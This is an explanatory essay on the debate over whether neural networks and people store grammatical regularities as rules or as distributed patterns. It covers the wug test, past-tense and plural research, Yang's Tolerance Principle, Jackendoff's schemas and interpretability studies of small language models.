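# Whether Learned Regularities in Neural Networks Are Stored Rules or Distributed Patterns

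## What the dispute is about

People can put the right ending on a word they have never heard. An English speaker who has just learned the word "wug" will call two of them "wugs". A language model, a computer program trained on a large amount of text to predict how a passage continues, will do the same. Linguists, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about what the speaker or the program has stored that makes this possible. It might be a single rule that adds -s to any noun, or a large number of remembered examples, such as "bug, bugs" and "mug, mugs", that the new word resembles. Many proposed answers lie between these two. The argument has continued since 1986, when two psychologists published a neural network that formed English past tenses without any explicit rule.

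### Regular, irregular and in between

The wug comes from an experiment in Jean Berko's *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958). Berko showed children aged four to seven a drawing of a bird-like animal, called it a wug, then pointed to two more and left them to finish the sentence "There are two ...". Ninety-one per cent of the children said "wugs", as did all twelve adults. Berko used invented words because children could not have memorised a plural like "gutches", as they might have memorised "witches".

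That reasoning rules out memory for the word itself but not analogy, which means handling a new item by its similarity to remembered examples. A speaker could model the plural of "wug" on those of "bug", "mug" and "rug", which each differ from it by one consonant. Berko took the result as evidence of a rule, which is a single operation stated over a variable (an open slot that any item of the right kind can fill). The rule "add -s to N", where N is any noun, applies to "dog" and "wug" alike because it depends only on their being nouns.

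The children Berko tested had not fully mastered the English plural. Its ending has three pronunciations: an "s" sound in "hats", a "z" sound in "dogs" and an extra syllable in "glasses". While 91% of the children could produce "glasses", only 36% could make "tasses" from the invented word "tass"; most said "one tass, two tass". So a learner can know several words that share a pattern without extending it to new ones. A regularity is a pattern that many items share, and linguists call it productive only if speakers freely extend it to new items.

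Regular forms follow the main pattern ("bake, baked") and irregular forms depart from it ("go, went"). Some irregular forms depart further than others, and Seidenberg and Plaut (2014), in *Quasiregularity and Its Discontents*, call such a system quasi-regular. "Kept" ends in a "t" sound, like the regular "stepped", but also changes the vowel of "keep". "Ran" keeps the consonants of "run", while "went" has nothing in common with "go". Speakers can even inflect new words like a small family of irregular ones. When Berko asked twelve adults for the past tense of the invented verb "gling", nine said "glang" or "glung", on the model of "ring, rang" and "cling, clung", though almost no children did.

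How often a learner meets a pattern may also matter, and there are two ways to count this. Type frequency is the number of different words that show the pattern. McClelland and Patterson (2002), in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, cite a count in which 86% of the 1,000 most common English verbs form their past tense regularly. Token frequency is how often those words appear in speech or text. By this measure, a single irregular form such as "went" can occur more often than hundreds of regular ones.

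An idiom is a stored phrase whose meaning can't be worked out from its parts. "Chew the fat" means to chat, and a speaker has to learn it whole. Idioms seem to be the opposite of grammar because they are learned one by one rather than formed by rules, yet people say "chewed the fat" with the regular past-tense ending. Whether idioms and grammar are really opposites is one of the points in dispute.

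Language models pass Berko's test. In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) gave thirty invented nouns in each of four languages to forty native speakers and to six models, which newer ones have since overtaken. English speakers produced the expected plural 84.8% of the time, and the best model, Mistral, did so every time. An older model, BERT, failed in all four languages; without it, the overall difference between people and models was not significant. People and models also shared some mistakes, such as "sungi" for the plural of "sungus". But each invented noun was a real one with its first consonant changed ("bocket", "capkin"), so high scores are equally consistent with a rule and with analogy to the real nouns, and telling the two apart requires looking inside the models.

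### What is inside a network

A neural network consists of connected units. Each unit has a number, its activation, and each connection has a weight. A unit's activation depends on the sum of its incoming activations, each multiplied by the weight on its connection. Pater (2018), in *Generative linguistics and neural networks at 60*, gives an example with two input units, one that is on for black objects and one that is on for stars. Their connections to a single output unit have weights of 0.75 and 0.34, and the output unit comes on when its total exceeds 0.5. A black diamond (0.75) and a black star (1.09) therefore turn it on, while a white star (0.34) does not. The network picks out black objects using only two weights and a threshold, with no statement that it should do so. But it treats every black object alike, as a rule would, so the terms of the dispute become hard to apply even to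 a network of three units.

Larger networks have hidden units between input and output. The network in Pater's next example picks out objects that are black or stars but not both. It uses a hidden unit that activates only when an object is both black and a star, which lowers the output.

Training sets the weights by repeatedly comparing the network's output for an input with the right answer and shifting the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Training hidden units requires a method called backpropagation, which became workable when researchers replaced on-or-off units with units whose activation rises smoothly. If a network learning plurals is corrected on "bug", its output for "wug" also changes, because the two words share most of their sounds and therefore most of their active input units.

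A language model is a very large network of this kind. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer, which passes these lists through a stack of layers. Some parts of a layer move information from one position in the text to another. Other parts are banks of hidden units, which researchers call the transformer's neurons. Finally, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. After a sentence about one wug and then another, a model that has learned the plural pattern will put most of its probability on a continuation with -s.

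Networks can represent items in two ways. In a local representation, one unit or very few stand for one item, so four units can stand for four nouns. In a distributed representation, each item involves many units and each unit serves many items. Four on-or-off units then yield sixteen patterns, and "wug" and "bug" can have three of the four units in common. This overlap lets learning about one word carry over to the other. Because words share units, damage to a single unit disturbs many words a little instead of wiping out one.

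In interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, a feature is a property of the input that a network encodes and uses, in one neuron or a combination of neurons. Models can overlay more features than they have neurons, which makes the features hard to pick out. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, looked for the feature behind the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on the next word's sound, not its spelling, as "an hour" and "a university" show. In three small language models, they found one weighted combination of the numbers in an embedding, called a "direction", that separated words with an initial vowel sound from the rest. Although they had fitted it only on words whose spelling and sound agree, it correctly sorted 129 of 132 exceptions.

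A network may contain a detectable property that it doesn't use, so researchers change its internal activity or weights to see what a part causes. Kim and Lee built 500 artificial words as lists of numbers and varied only the vowel direction, which moved the models' preference from "a" to "an". In ordinary sentences, changing the matching component where the article was due reversed the models' choice in roughly 84 to 90% of cases at the most effective layers.

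A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out one behaviour. For plurals, it might include parts that detect the word "two", parts that carry the noun forward and parts that raise the probability of -s. Kim and Lee identify a feature and give evidence that the models use it, but they leave finding the circuit to later work. They say that "rule-like" describes what the models do, and that their experiments cannot show whether a symbolic rule produces this behaviour.

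### Three questions in one phrase

The dispute over whether a network has learned a rule or a pattern involves at least three questions. The first is whether one mechanism serves every noun, or each noun or small family of nouns has its own. The second is whether the behaviour is all-or-none or comes in degrees, stronger for some nouns than for others. The third is whether the mechanism is in a few parts of the network or in many.

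The debate encouraged people to answer all of these questions at once. McClelland and Patterson compare the psychologist Steven Pinker's rule theory with their own connectionist theory, in which a network of weighted connections produces the past tense without rules. On Pinker's theory, as they present it, children acquire the regular past tense suddenly, it applies to all verbs uniformly, and brain damage or a genetic defect can eliminate it while sparing the irregular forms. Connectionism predicts the opposite on each point, so they argue that evidence against one theory supports the other. That may be fair to those two theories, but it is a poor guide to the alternatives, because a theory can accept some of these properties and reject others.

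Pater argues that rules and networks can share many properties. A rule can have a probability of applying. Rules need not be few or general, since linguists have long written narrow ones for irregular families such as "take, took". A network can be strictly deterministic, like the one for black objects, and can contain variables. *Rules vs. Analogy in English Past Tenses* (Albright and Hayes, 2003) describes a program that learns many rules and gives each a confidence score based on how well the rule performs across the vocabulary. The program is graded even though it doesn't use analogy.

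An invented case makes the separation plainer. Imagine three networks that have each learned the English plural and that all turn "wug" into "wugs".

- Network A has 1,000 units that become active for any noun when the context calls for a plural. Each adds 0.001 to a total, and the network attaches -s if the total exceeds 0.5. This is one mechanism for the whole class, and it is all-or-none, but no unit matters much. A researcher could delete 400 of them and still get "wugs". With 500 gone, every regular plural would fail together.
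- Network B has a single plural neuron. Its activation is higher for nouns that sound familiar, say 0.9 for "wug" and 0.4 for "sungus", and the probability of -s equals that activation. There is again one mechanism, this time in one place, and it works by degrees.
- Network C has a separate unit for each noun in its training data. "Wug" activates the units for "bug", "mug" and "rug", each adds support for its own plural pattern, and the network always produces the pattern with the most support. No operation covers the class as a whole, yet the output is as clean as network A's. Delete the unit for "mug" and "mugs" survives, because the neighbours supply the same ending. Delete the unit for "man" and "men" becomes "mans".

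*Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) implements the last of these in a model that stores every form in its training data, compares a new word with all of them and picks the type of output with the highest total similarity.

Real models are harder to sort than these. A language model's output is always a probability, so a figure of 97% for -s is weak evidence about whether the mechanism is graded. A rule that misfires three times in a hundred would produce that figure, and so would a comparison with remembered nouns. Stronger evidence of a graded mechanism would be a figure that rises and falls with the noun's resemblance to familiar ones. Whether a regularity is stored in one place depends on what counts as a part of the network. The vowel feature that Kim and Lee found is a single direction, but a direction can draw on every number in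 the embedding.

### Four positions

Pinker and colleagues hold that a rule with a variable produces the regular forms, while an associative memory supplies the irregular ones. The linguist Ray Jackendoff holds that the rules of grammar are schemas, pieces of linguistic structure with one or more open slots, stored in the same mental lexicon as words and idioms (Jackendoff and Audring 2020, *Relational Morphology*). Connectionists such as McClelland and Patterson hold that one network of graded connections produces both regular and irregular forms, and that a "rule" only approximately describes its behaviour. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky and others hold that distributed patterns of activity can carry out operations on variables, so a network may follow a rule that no single unit contains.

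## The view that regular patterns are rules and exceptions are memorised

Pinker developed the words-and-rules theory with the linguist Alan Prince and the neuroscientist Michael Ullman. It starts from every speaker's ability to remember words and to combine them into sentences that nobody has said before. Speakers have to memorise what "duck" means, for example, because its sound doesn't resemble a duck. Pinker argues in *Words and Rules* that a separate mental system handles each ability, and that the past tense is a good place to look for the two systems. "Walked" and "came" are both single words and do the same job in a sentence, so if the mind treats them differently, that is probably because it produces them differently.

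### How the two routes work

Suppose a speaker needs the past tense of "hold". The stem goes to memory and to the rule at the same time. Memory contains "held", marked as a past tense, and finding it sends a signal that stops the rule, so the speaker doesn't say "holded". A new verb such as "mosh" has no past tense in memory, so the rule runs and produces "moshed". The rule needs only the label "verb", so the verb's sound, meaning and frequency make no difference.

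Children's errors follow from the same arrangement. A child who has rarely heard "broke" may fail to retrieve it, and the rule then produces "breaked". Pinker reports that children get about 95% of irregular past tenses right, and that the more often a parent used an irregular form, the less often the child regularised it. This held for all nineteen children whose speech Pinker and colleagues examined.

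The 180 or so irregular verbs of English fall into families that speakers sometimes extend to new verbs, as Berko's adults did with "gling". When the linguists Joan Bybee and Carol Moder asked students for the past tense of "spling", which closely resembles "cling" and "fling", about 80% said "splang" or "splung". About half chose an irregular form for "krink", a looser match, and a fifth did for "vin". To explain this, Pinker proposes that memory links the sounds of words as well as whole words, much as a connectionist network does. He therefore accepts most of the connectionist account of irregular verbs but disputes its account of regular ones.

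McClelland and Patterson think the concession doesn't go far enough. If a remembered form stops the rule, then either memory or the rule produces a past tense, never both. Yet by their count 177 of 181 irregular verbs keep part of the regular pattern, and 59% have past tenses that end in "d" or "t". Under the words-and-rules theory, the regular pattern can play no part in forming "kept".

The theory makes several predictions that a single network seems unlikely to match. How often people have heard a form should affect how easily they produce or accept it only if the form is irregular. People should be able to add the regular ending to verbs that sound like no other verb. And because the theory assigns regular and irregular forms to separate systems, brain damage should be able to impair either system while largely sparing the other.

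### Frequency and unfamiliar sounds

Ullman asked people to rate how natural several hundred past-tense forms sounded. For irregular verbs, ratings rose with the frequency of the form (a correlation of 0.35, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), even after Ullman allowed for how natural the stem sounded. Ratings for regular verbs did not rise with frequency (−0.14). Pinker illustrates the difference with two sentences. "I don't know how she bore that guy" sounds odd because people rarely use this sense of the irregular verb "bear" in the past tense. "None of them ever suffered fools gladly" sounds fine, although this use of the regular verb "suffer" is also rare in the past tense.

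A single network can produce much the same difference. In the kind that McClelland and Patterson describe, all verbs share connections. Every regular verb strengthens the connections that add -ed, so a rare one like "abate" benefits from training on all the others, and its own frequency matters little. "Kept" also needs connections specific to "keep" and a few similar verbs, and only those verbs train them. The words-and-rules theory also lets speakers store some regular forms, and Ullman found frequency effects for regular forms that compete with irregular ones, such as "dived" beside "dove". Frequency effects therefore distinguish the two theories less clearly than they first appear to. This also matters for language models, because *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* relies partly on frequency in testing GPT-J.

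Odd-sounding verbs look like a sharper test. Sandeep Prasada and Pinker invented some verbs that resemble many regular ones, such as "plip", and others that break the sound patterns of English, such as "ploamph". People supplied "ploamphed" almost as readily as "plipped". The 1986 past-tense network produced "plipped" but turned "trilb" into "treelilt" and "smairf" into "sprurice". Pinker and Prince had already criticised the network for this kind of failure.

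When people rated the forms instead of producing them, sound did seem to matter, and "ploamphed" got lower ratings. Prasada and Pinker blamed the strangeness of "ploamph" itself and subtracted the rating of each stem to correct for it. McClelland and Patterson object that the correction may remove a real effect. They point to Albright and Hayes, who used only invented verbs that sound like good English and still found that people rated regular forms higher when the verb's sound put it in a reliably regular group. For instance, the corpus Albright and Hayes used contains over 300 verbs that end in sounds like those of "rush" and "laugh", and every one is regular. The finding is evidence against a single rule that ignores sound, but not against rules in general, since Albright and Hayes's own program uses rules.

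The theory also predicts that a word takes the regular form when its structure prevents it from using an irregular form stored in memory. A compound normally takes its properties from its last part, so a workman is a kind of man and the plural is "workmen". But a low-life is a person, not a kind of life, so on Pinker's account the compound can't take its plural from "life" and the rule supplies "low-lifes". Similarly, a baseball player "flied out" because this verb comes from the noun "fly", a ball hit high in the air. A new meaning alone does not make a word regular, since people still say "snowmen" and "caught a cold".

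McClelland and Patterson cite experiments by the psychologist Michael Ramscar as evidence against this view. When a story suggested that the invented verb "frink" meant something like "drink", people tended to give its past tense as "frank". When the story suggested something like "blink", more of them said "frinked". Their ratings did not depend on whether they thought the verb came from a noun. If Ramscar is right, meaning influences even the choice of the regular ending, although the rule is supposed to apply regardless of meaning.

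### A rare ending as the default

English is an imperfect test of this theory. Most of its verbs are regular, so people might extend -ed to new verbs simply because it is the most common pattern. A better test would be a language in which the default ending is rare, and Pinker argues that German is one. Only about 7% of German nouns form their plural with -s, yet speakers use it for odd-sounding nouns ("Plaupfs"), surnames ("die Thomas Manns"), many borrowed words, and shortened words such as "Sozis", from the word for socialist. Children also overuse it, in errors such as "Manns" for "men".

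Pinker then argues that most English verbs became regular because -ed was the default, which reverses the usual explanation that -ed became the default because most verbs were regular. English borrowed many verbs from French and Latin, and it freely makes verbs out of nouns. Both kinds of new verb take the default ending.

Connectionists reply that a default should apply uniformly, and the German plural -s does not. Hahn and Nakisa asked German speakers for the plurals of many kinds of noun for which memory should fail. McClelland and Patterson point out that only surnames took -s almost every time. Two members of the Mann family are "Manns", but two girls called Ulrike can be "Ulriken". Borrowed words take -s more often if they end in a full vowel, so sound also matters. Speakers clearly extend -s far beyond its share of the vocabulary, which is a problem for any theory in which the majority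 pattern wins, but they don't apply it to all nouns alike.

### Patients with opposite deficits

Ullman, Pinker and colleagues gave patients sentences such as "Every day I like to ..., yesterday I ..." and asked them to fill in the past tense. One patient had agrammatic aphasia from damage towards the front of the left hemisphere. He struggled to build sentences but was better at finding words. He got 69% of irregular verbs right, but only 20% of regular ones and 5% of invented ones. Another patient had anomic aphasia from damage further back. He spoke fluently but had trouble finding words, and he got 90% of regular verbs right and 63% of irregular ones.

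Two patients with opposite problems are stronger evidence than one, because regular verbs might simply be harder to produce, which would explain the first patient's errors but not the second's. People with Alzheimer's disease who had trouble finding words resembled the second patient (89% of regular verbs correct, 60% of irregular). The more impaired people with Parkinson's disease did better on irregular verbs (80% of regular verbs correct, 88% of irregular). Ullman later proposed that the brain system that stores facts also stores words, and that the system that learns skills handles the rule.

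Tyler, De Mornay Davies and colleagues observe in *Dissociations in processing past tense morphology* that connectionists claim to model these results within one system. For patients who find regular verbs harder, the proposed cause is that regular forms are harder to pronounce. In Ullman's materials, the regular past tenses ended in 2.0 consonants on average and the irregular ones in 1.2. McClelland, Patterson and their colleagues found ten patients who did better on irregular verbs (37% correct) than on regular ones (20%). On lists matched for complexity of sound, the same patients scored 26% on irregular verbs and 29% on regular ones. The irregular advantage also vanished when the patients repeated words. It persisted when they read aloud (41% against 27%), perhaps because irregular forms such as "ground" and "rose" also name concrete things.

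Connectionists explain the opposite deficit with a network by Marc Joanisse and Mark Seidenberg that has separate groups of units for sound and meaning. Damage to the meaning units impairs performance on irregular verbs most, because the network has to identify the verb to override the regular pattern. The network has one meaning unit for each word, which defenders of the words-and-rules theory say amounts to a mental dictionary. Both sides accept that damage in different places has different effects, but they disagree about what those places contain.

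### Why a rule needs a variable

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who worked with Pinker on the German plural, asked what a network must contain to behave as if it had a rule. *Relations between Variables* (Marcus, 2001) concentrates on operations that apply to every item of some kind and give each one a different output. Examples are adding -ing to a verb and copying, which mathematicians call the identity function, f(x) = x. Stored answers don't help with these operations because every new input requires a new output.

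A learner sees four examples in which the output repeats the input: 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000. The learner must then give the output for 1111. People whom Marcus asked nearly always say 1111, but 1110 fits the examples equally well, because the last digit has always been 0. Someone who has worked out that f(x) = x can substitute 1111 for x even though no earlier example ended in 1.

A simple network with four input units and four output units, one for each digit, can be trained on the same examples. The last output should be 0 in every example, so the network learns to keep that unit off. Training also adjusts a weight only when the unit feeding it is active, and the last input unit is never active in these examples. The network therefore learns nothing about how to treat a final 1, and will probably answer 1110.

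A different way of coding the input avoids the problem. If a single input unit takes the number itself as its activation and connects to a single output unit with a weight of 1, the network copies any number, including numbers not in its training data. With a weight of 2, it doubles them. Such a network must apply some operation of this sort to every input, so it could never learn a telephone book, where no general relation connects the names to the numbers.

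The important factor is therefore how many units the network devotes to each variable. A network with one unit per variable has a rule built in, while a network with several may or may not learn one. Marcus separates this from the contrast between local and distributed representations, since even a local network, with one unit per word, spreads the variable "current word" over all those units.

The argument is therefore compatible with neural networks following rules. If a network with many units per variable copies everything correctly, Marcus counts it as containing a rule, whatever its designers call it. Language models represent each token with many numbers, so the argument doesn't settle whether they contain rules.

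The view also leaves open which human abilities involve variables. Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-old infants two minutes of three-syllable "sentences" with a fixed pattern, such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li". The infants then heard sentences made of new syllables and looked longer towards those that broke the pattern, such as "wo fe fe". This suggests they had learned something about position and sameness that did not depend on particular syllables. By contrast, when other researchers secretly distorted the feedback adults got while pointing at targets, the adults adjusted their aim mainly near the spots they had practised.

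### How many exceptions a rule can bear

None of this explains how a child finds out which patterns are productive. The linguist Charles Yang, who also believes in rules, proposes a numerical test called the Tolerance Principle. As Yang, in *A User's Guide to the Tolerance Principle*, states it, a rule that could apply to N different words is productive if and only if its number of exceptions, e, satisfies

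$$e \le \frac{N}{\ln N}$$

where ln N is the natural logarithm of N. For 100 words, ln N is about 4.61 and the limit is 21.7, so the rule survives 21 exceptions but not 22. For 1,000 words, ln N is about 6.91 and the rule survives 144. The tolerable share falls from 21% to 14%, which makes rules easier to learn from a small vocabulary. Yang finds 1,022 verbs in the past tense in a large collection of speech to children, of which 127 are irregular. The limit for that many verbs is 147, so -ed passes.

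The formula comes from an estimate of how long it takes to find the right form. Yang assumes that a speaker with a rule runs through the exceptions one at a time, commonest first, and applies the rule only after passing them all. A speaker without a rule has to search a list of all N words. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, by which the second most common word occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. The word at rank i takes i steps to reach and has a probability of 1/(i × H_N), where H_N stands for 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/N. Each word thus adds 1/H_N to the average search, and the whole list takes N/H_N steps. With a rule, an exception takes e/H_e steps on average and every other word takes e steps, so the average is

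$$\frac{e}{N}\cdot\frac{e}{H_e}+\left(1-\frac{e}{N}\right)e$$

For 100 words, the full list takes 19.3 steps on average. A rule with 10 exceptions is faster, at 9.3 steps, but one with 40 exceptions is slower, at 27.7. The break-even point is a little above 20 exceptions. For large N, ln N approximates H_N, so the limit is approximately N/ln N.

The principle conflicts with connectionism because it treats a pattern as either productive or not, with nothing in between, and counts only type frequency. A pattern can also stop being productive as a vocabulary grows. Yang finds that 30 of the 40 most frequent English verbs of giving and telling allow the pattern of "give me the book", which leaves few enough exceptions for a rule. Among the top 50, 16 do not allow it, which is too many. This would explain why young children say things like "I said them no" and later stop.

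If a pattern fails the test, the learner can divide the words into smaller groups and try again. *The Greedy and Recursive Search for Morphological Productivity* (2021) also describes this procedure. German plurals require it because the most widespread ending covers only 37.5% of some 450 nouns common in speech to children. When Yang divides the nouns by gender and final sound, four endings each become productive within their own groups, leaving -s, which has no restrictions, as the default. The result supports Pinker's account of -s but weakens the division between words and rules, because rules then produce most of the German plurals that Pinker's theory assigns to memory.

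Experiments with children fit the principle closely. Kathryn Schuler, Yang and Elissa Newport taught nine invented nouns to children aged five to seven. The limit for nine nouns is four exceptions. When five nouns shared a plural ending and four did not, nearly all the children extended the ending to new nouns. When only three shared it, none of the children did. Rushen Shi and Emeryse Emond found a similar threshold in fourteen-month-old infants, who heard sixteen sentences, most of which followed a word-order rule. The limit for sixteen sentences is 5.77, and the infants generalised the rule when there were five exceptions but not when there were six.

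Adults in Schuler's experiments behaved differently, roughly matching how often they had heard each form. *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (Friedman, Harnad and Shi, 2026) cites another study in which type and token frequency both affected adults. Yang replies that adults approach artificial languages differently from children, and that adults learning English as a second language do form productive rules. Recordings of children are less decisive. Pinker and colleagues observed that one boy's use of -ed rose from 0 to 100% within three months, but the 100% figure is based on eight observations. McClelland and Patterson report a re-analysis that found a gradual rise in all three children studied.

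The derivation is also open to question. Jackendoff and Eva Wittenberg doubt that the brain, which does many things at once, searches a list item by item. Yang answers that a parallel brain can still produce serial behaviour, and that the speed at which people recognise a word follows its frequency rank more closely than its raw frequency. But Yang admits to being puzzled by how well the formula works. For nine nouns, the exact calculation allows only three exceptions, but the children followed the rougher approximation, which allows four. The infants heard every word equally often, contrary to Zipf's law. The experiments therefore support the threshold much better than they support its derivation.

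Friedman and colleagues tested the principle on BabyBERTa, a small transformer designed to learn from about as much language as a child hears. They trained many copies from scratch on sentences of invented words. In most sentences, three words were followed by the same three words with the first two swapped. In the exceptions, the last two were swapped instead. They then used new words to test whether the model assigned the regular order a higher probability than an order that was not in its training data.

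Accuracy showed no significant jump at Yang's limit in any of the six conditions examined, and models often did well with more exceptions than the limit allows. Repetition also affected learning, although under the principle it shouldn't. After four passes through the data, models learned nothing from 4,000 sentences or fewer, but after ten passes they learned something from 2,000. A model could pass the test without preferring the regular order to the exceptional one, which may account for some of the success above the limit. The missing jump and the effect of repetition are harder to dismiss, and both fit the connectionist picture of gradual learning. However, the infants had needed only sixteen sentences, so BabyBERTa's failure to follow the principle is little evidence about whether children follow it.

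## Jackendoff's view that grammatical patterns are stored like idioms

Pinker and Yang disagree about how much of German grammar consists of rules, but both separate rules from memorised words. Jackendoff drops this separation. In his view, English speakers store the plural in the same place and format as the word "cat" and the idiom "chew the fat". Like Pinker, and unlike connectionists, he thinks the plural contains a variable, but he thinks idioms can contain variables too.

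### Three linked structures

Jackendoff's general theory is called the Parallel Architecture, after the three kinds of structure he finds in every sentence: sound, syntax (the grammatical arrangement of words) and meaning. Each kind has its own units and its own ways of combining them, and links connect corresponding parts. Many linguists instead follow Noam Chomsky in deriving sound and meaning from syntax. Relational Morphology, which Jackendoff developed with the linguist Jenny Audring, extends the Parallel Architecture to the internal structure of words such as "cats" and "widen".

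Someone who knows the word "cat" has stored a sound, the category "noun" and a meaning, with links between them. In *A Parallel Architecture Perspective on Pre-activation and Prediction in Language Processing*, Huettig, Audring and Jackendoff write these links as shared numbers, so the sound, category and meaning of "cat" all carry a 1. A listener follows the links from the sound to the meaning, and a speaker follows them in the other direction.

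An entry in this format can be longer than one word. In *Alternative Minimalist Visions of Language*, Jackendoff uses the American game show *Wheel of Fortune*, whose contestants guess phrases letter by letter, to estimate how many longer expressions people know. Many of the puzzles are familiar expressions such as "all hands on deck". The show has used four or five puzzles a day for decades without running out, so he concludes that speakers know tens of thousands of such expressions, roughly as many as the words they know. Contestants can guess "all hands on deck" because they have that phrase in memory, unlike "all feet on deck".

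These expressions are a problem for the view that memory holds only what the rules can't produce. "All hands on deck" consists of ordinary words in an ordinary arrangement with more or less the expected meaning. Speakers could build it from the rules, yet they have evidently stored it. Jackendoff also cites experiments by Harald Baayen and colleagues as evidence that people store common regular plurals. If memory is this redundant, a form's regularity doesn't show that speakers assemble it each time.

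### From "cat" to the verb phrase

Stored items differ in how much of their structure is fixed. "Cat" is completely fixed, and so is "chew the fat", although it is a whole verb phrase (a verb and the words that depend on it). The meaning "chat" is linked to the whole phrase, and no single word carries any part of it. But "chew" is still an ordinary verb in the syntax, so people say "chewed the fat".

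The idiom "take NP to task", meaning to criticise someone, has a gap, NP, that any noun phrase can fill, such as "the minister" or "my brother". The noun phrase names the person criticised. In "laugh your head off", the gap is the verb. People can also sing, drink or sleep their heads off, and in each case the idiom adds the meaning "excessively".

"Widen", "darken", "harden", "tighten" and "sharpen" each consist of an adjective followed by -en, and mean to become, or to make something, wide, dark and so on. Jackendoff and Audring represent this shared pattern as a schema with a fixed ending and a variable for the adjective. The plural schema also has a fixed ending, with a variable for the noun.

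The verb phrase itself is at the far end. Its schema, which covers "throw the pail" and "eat a cookie", is just a verb followed by a noun phrase. Both parts are variables, and the schema has no sound or meaning of its own. Jackendoff and Audring point out that English puts the verb before its object and Turkish puts it after, with no difference in meaning. Speakers of each language have therefore learned something purely syntactic, and they store it alongside their words.

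### How a stored pattern produces "wugs"

Suppose a child has just seen Berko's drawing and learned the word "wug". The table shows the new entry, the plural schema and the result of combining them, in a slightly simplified version of Huettig and colleagues' notation. The numbers are arbitrary labels, and x and y are variables that stand for labels still to be filled in. The schema gives the ending as "s", although the ending of "wugs" is pronounced "z".

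| | "Wug" | Plural schema | "Wugs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | $\text{WUG}_8$ | $[\text{PLUR}(X_x)]_y$ | $[\text{PLUR}(\text{WUG}_8)]_9$ |
| Syntax | $\text{N}_8$ | $[\text{N}_x\ \text{PLUR}_6]_y$ | $[\text{N}_8\ \text{PLUR}_6]_9$ |
| Sound | $\text{wug}_8$ | $[\ldots_x\ \text{s}_6]_y$ | $[\text{wug}_8\ \text{s}_6]_9$ |

Unification combines the word and the schema by overlaying them, so that the result keeps everything in both but includes what they share only once. "Wug" is a noun and the schema has a place for a noun, so these two parts become one. The variable x then takes the value 8 in all three rows, which puts the sound of "wug" before the "s" and its meaning inside "more than one". The new plural gets its own label, 9. As with Pinker's rule, the schema applies whatever the noun sounds like, unless a stored irregular form such as "children" blocks it.

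Unlike Pinker's rule, which is an instruction, the schema is a piece of structure. The only procedure is unification, which puts "my brother" into "take NP to task" and a verb into a verb phrase.

Chomsky's more recent theory builds sentences with a different operation, called Merge, which joins two items side by side. Jackendoff argues that Merge handles idioms badly. If words enter a sentence separately and each contributes its own meaning, "take" must mean "criticise" in "take to task", "rob" in "take to the cleaners" and "leave" in "take a powder", while the other words in these idioms mean nothing. Unification avoids this problem because speakers retrieve the whole idiom from memory. It can also do what Merge does, by filling the two slots of an empty two-part structure one after the other.

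### Schemas that produce nothing new

People have to learn the idiom "raining cats and dogs" whole, even though "cats" and "dogs" are regular plurals. Jackendoff and Audring account for this with a link between the stored idiom and the plural schema. The link makes the idiom easier to learn and process because part of it is already familiar, but it doesn't build any of the idiom. They call this use of the schema its relational function, and its use in forming new words such as "wugs" its generative function.

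The -en schema seems to have only the relational function. It connects "widen" with "darken", but Jackendoff and Audring report that English speakers do not produce or accept "louden" or "colden". They consider such patterns the norm when English forms one word from another. Hamunen (2022), reviewing their book in *Jackendoff, Ray & Audring, Jenny. 2020. The texture of the lexicon*, quotes their Relational Hypothesis, the general principle that speakers can use every schema relationally but only the productive ones generatively.

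Their notation marks the difference by the type of variable. An open variable accepts any item of the right kind, while a closed variable accepts only items the speaker has already stored in that pattern. The plural schema has an open variable for the noun, and the -en schema has a closed one for the adjective.

Jackendoff (2010) uses place names in *The Parallel Architecture and its Lexicon* to show that a single schema can have both an open variable and a closed one. English has "Beaver Creek", "Lake Michigan", "the Atlantic Ocean" and "the Bay of Fundy". Any name can go into these patterns, but speakers have to learn which pattern suits which kind of place. Someone naming an ocean on Saturn's moon Titan could call it "the Bojoric Ocean" but not "Ocean Bojoric". The variable for the name is open, while the variable for "ocean" or "lake" is closed. Productivity must therefore be a property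 of individual variables, because labeling the whole schema productive or unproductive could not record this difference.

Jackendoff's account covers irregular verbs without an additional mechanism. The meaning of "caught" divides into "catch" and past tense, but its sound does not divide the same way. An idiom such as "chew the fat" is the reverse, since its sound divides into words but its meaning does not. The pattern of "sing, sang" is a schema with about a dozen instances and a closed variable, which means it applies only to verbs stored with it. "Walk, walked" follows a schema with an open variable, which also accepts new verbs. Pinker uses separate systems for the two kinds of verb, whereas Jackendoff uses schemas for both.

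In Ullman's patients, brain damage impaired regular and irregular verbs separately. Jackendoff's single store does not immediately explain this, but retrieving "sang" and assembling "walked" are still different processes, and damage could affect one more than the other. The results are therefore weaker evidence against Jackendoff's view than against a theory with a single process for all verbs.

"Hatred" is an extreme case, since no other English word adds -red to a verb. Jackendoff and Audring say that a rule for a single item "is no rule at all", so they link "hate" directly to the first part of "hatred" without proposing a schema. This link still makes "hatred" easier to learn than "ibex", which has no familiar parts.

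Direct links between words also help when neither word is derived from the other. "Assassinate" contains the sound of "assassin", but an assassin is someone who assassinates, so the meaning of "assassin" contains that of "assassinate". A rule that formed one from the other would have to run in both directions.

### Is a rule an idiom with more instances?

In several places, Jackendoff comes close to saying that a rule differs from an idiom only in its number of instances. Huettig and colleagues cite his book *Foundations of Language* (2002) for the claim that words and rules need no further distinction. In *Alternative Minimalist Visions of Language*, he describes a "smooth transition" from the fixed idiom "kick the bucket" to the most general principles of phrase structure. In the remark about "hatred", the number of instances even decides whether a pattern is a rule.

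But the slogan misstates the theory. Jackendoff says a rule differs from a word in having variables, which something else must fill. His 2020 account with Audring adds that a variable may be open or closed. Neither property measures how many instances a pattern has.

"Take NP to task" has unlimited instances, since people can take anyone to task, but it is still an idiom because nobody could work out its meaning from "take" and "task". Being an idiom depends on how meaning is linked to the words, and being productive depends on having an open variable, so an item can have both properties or, like "cat", neither.

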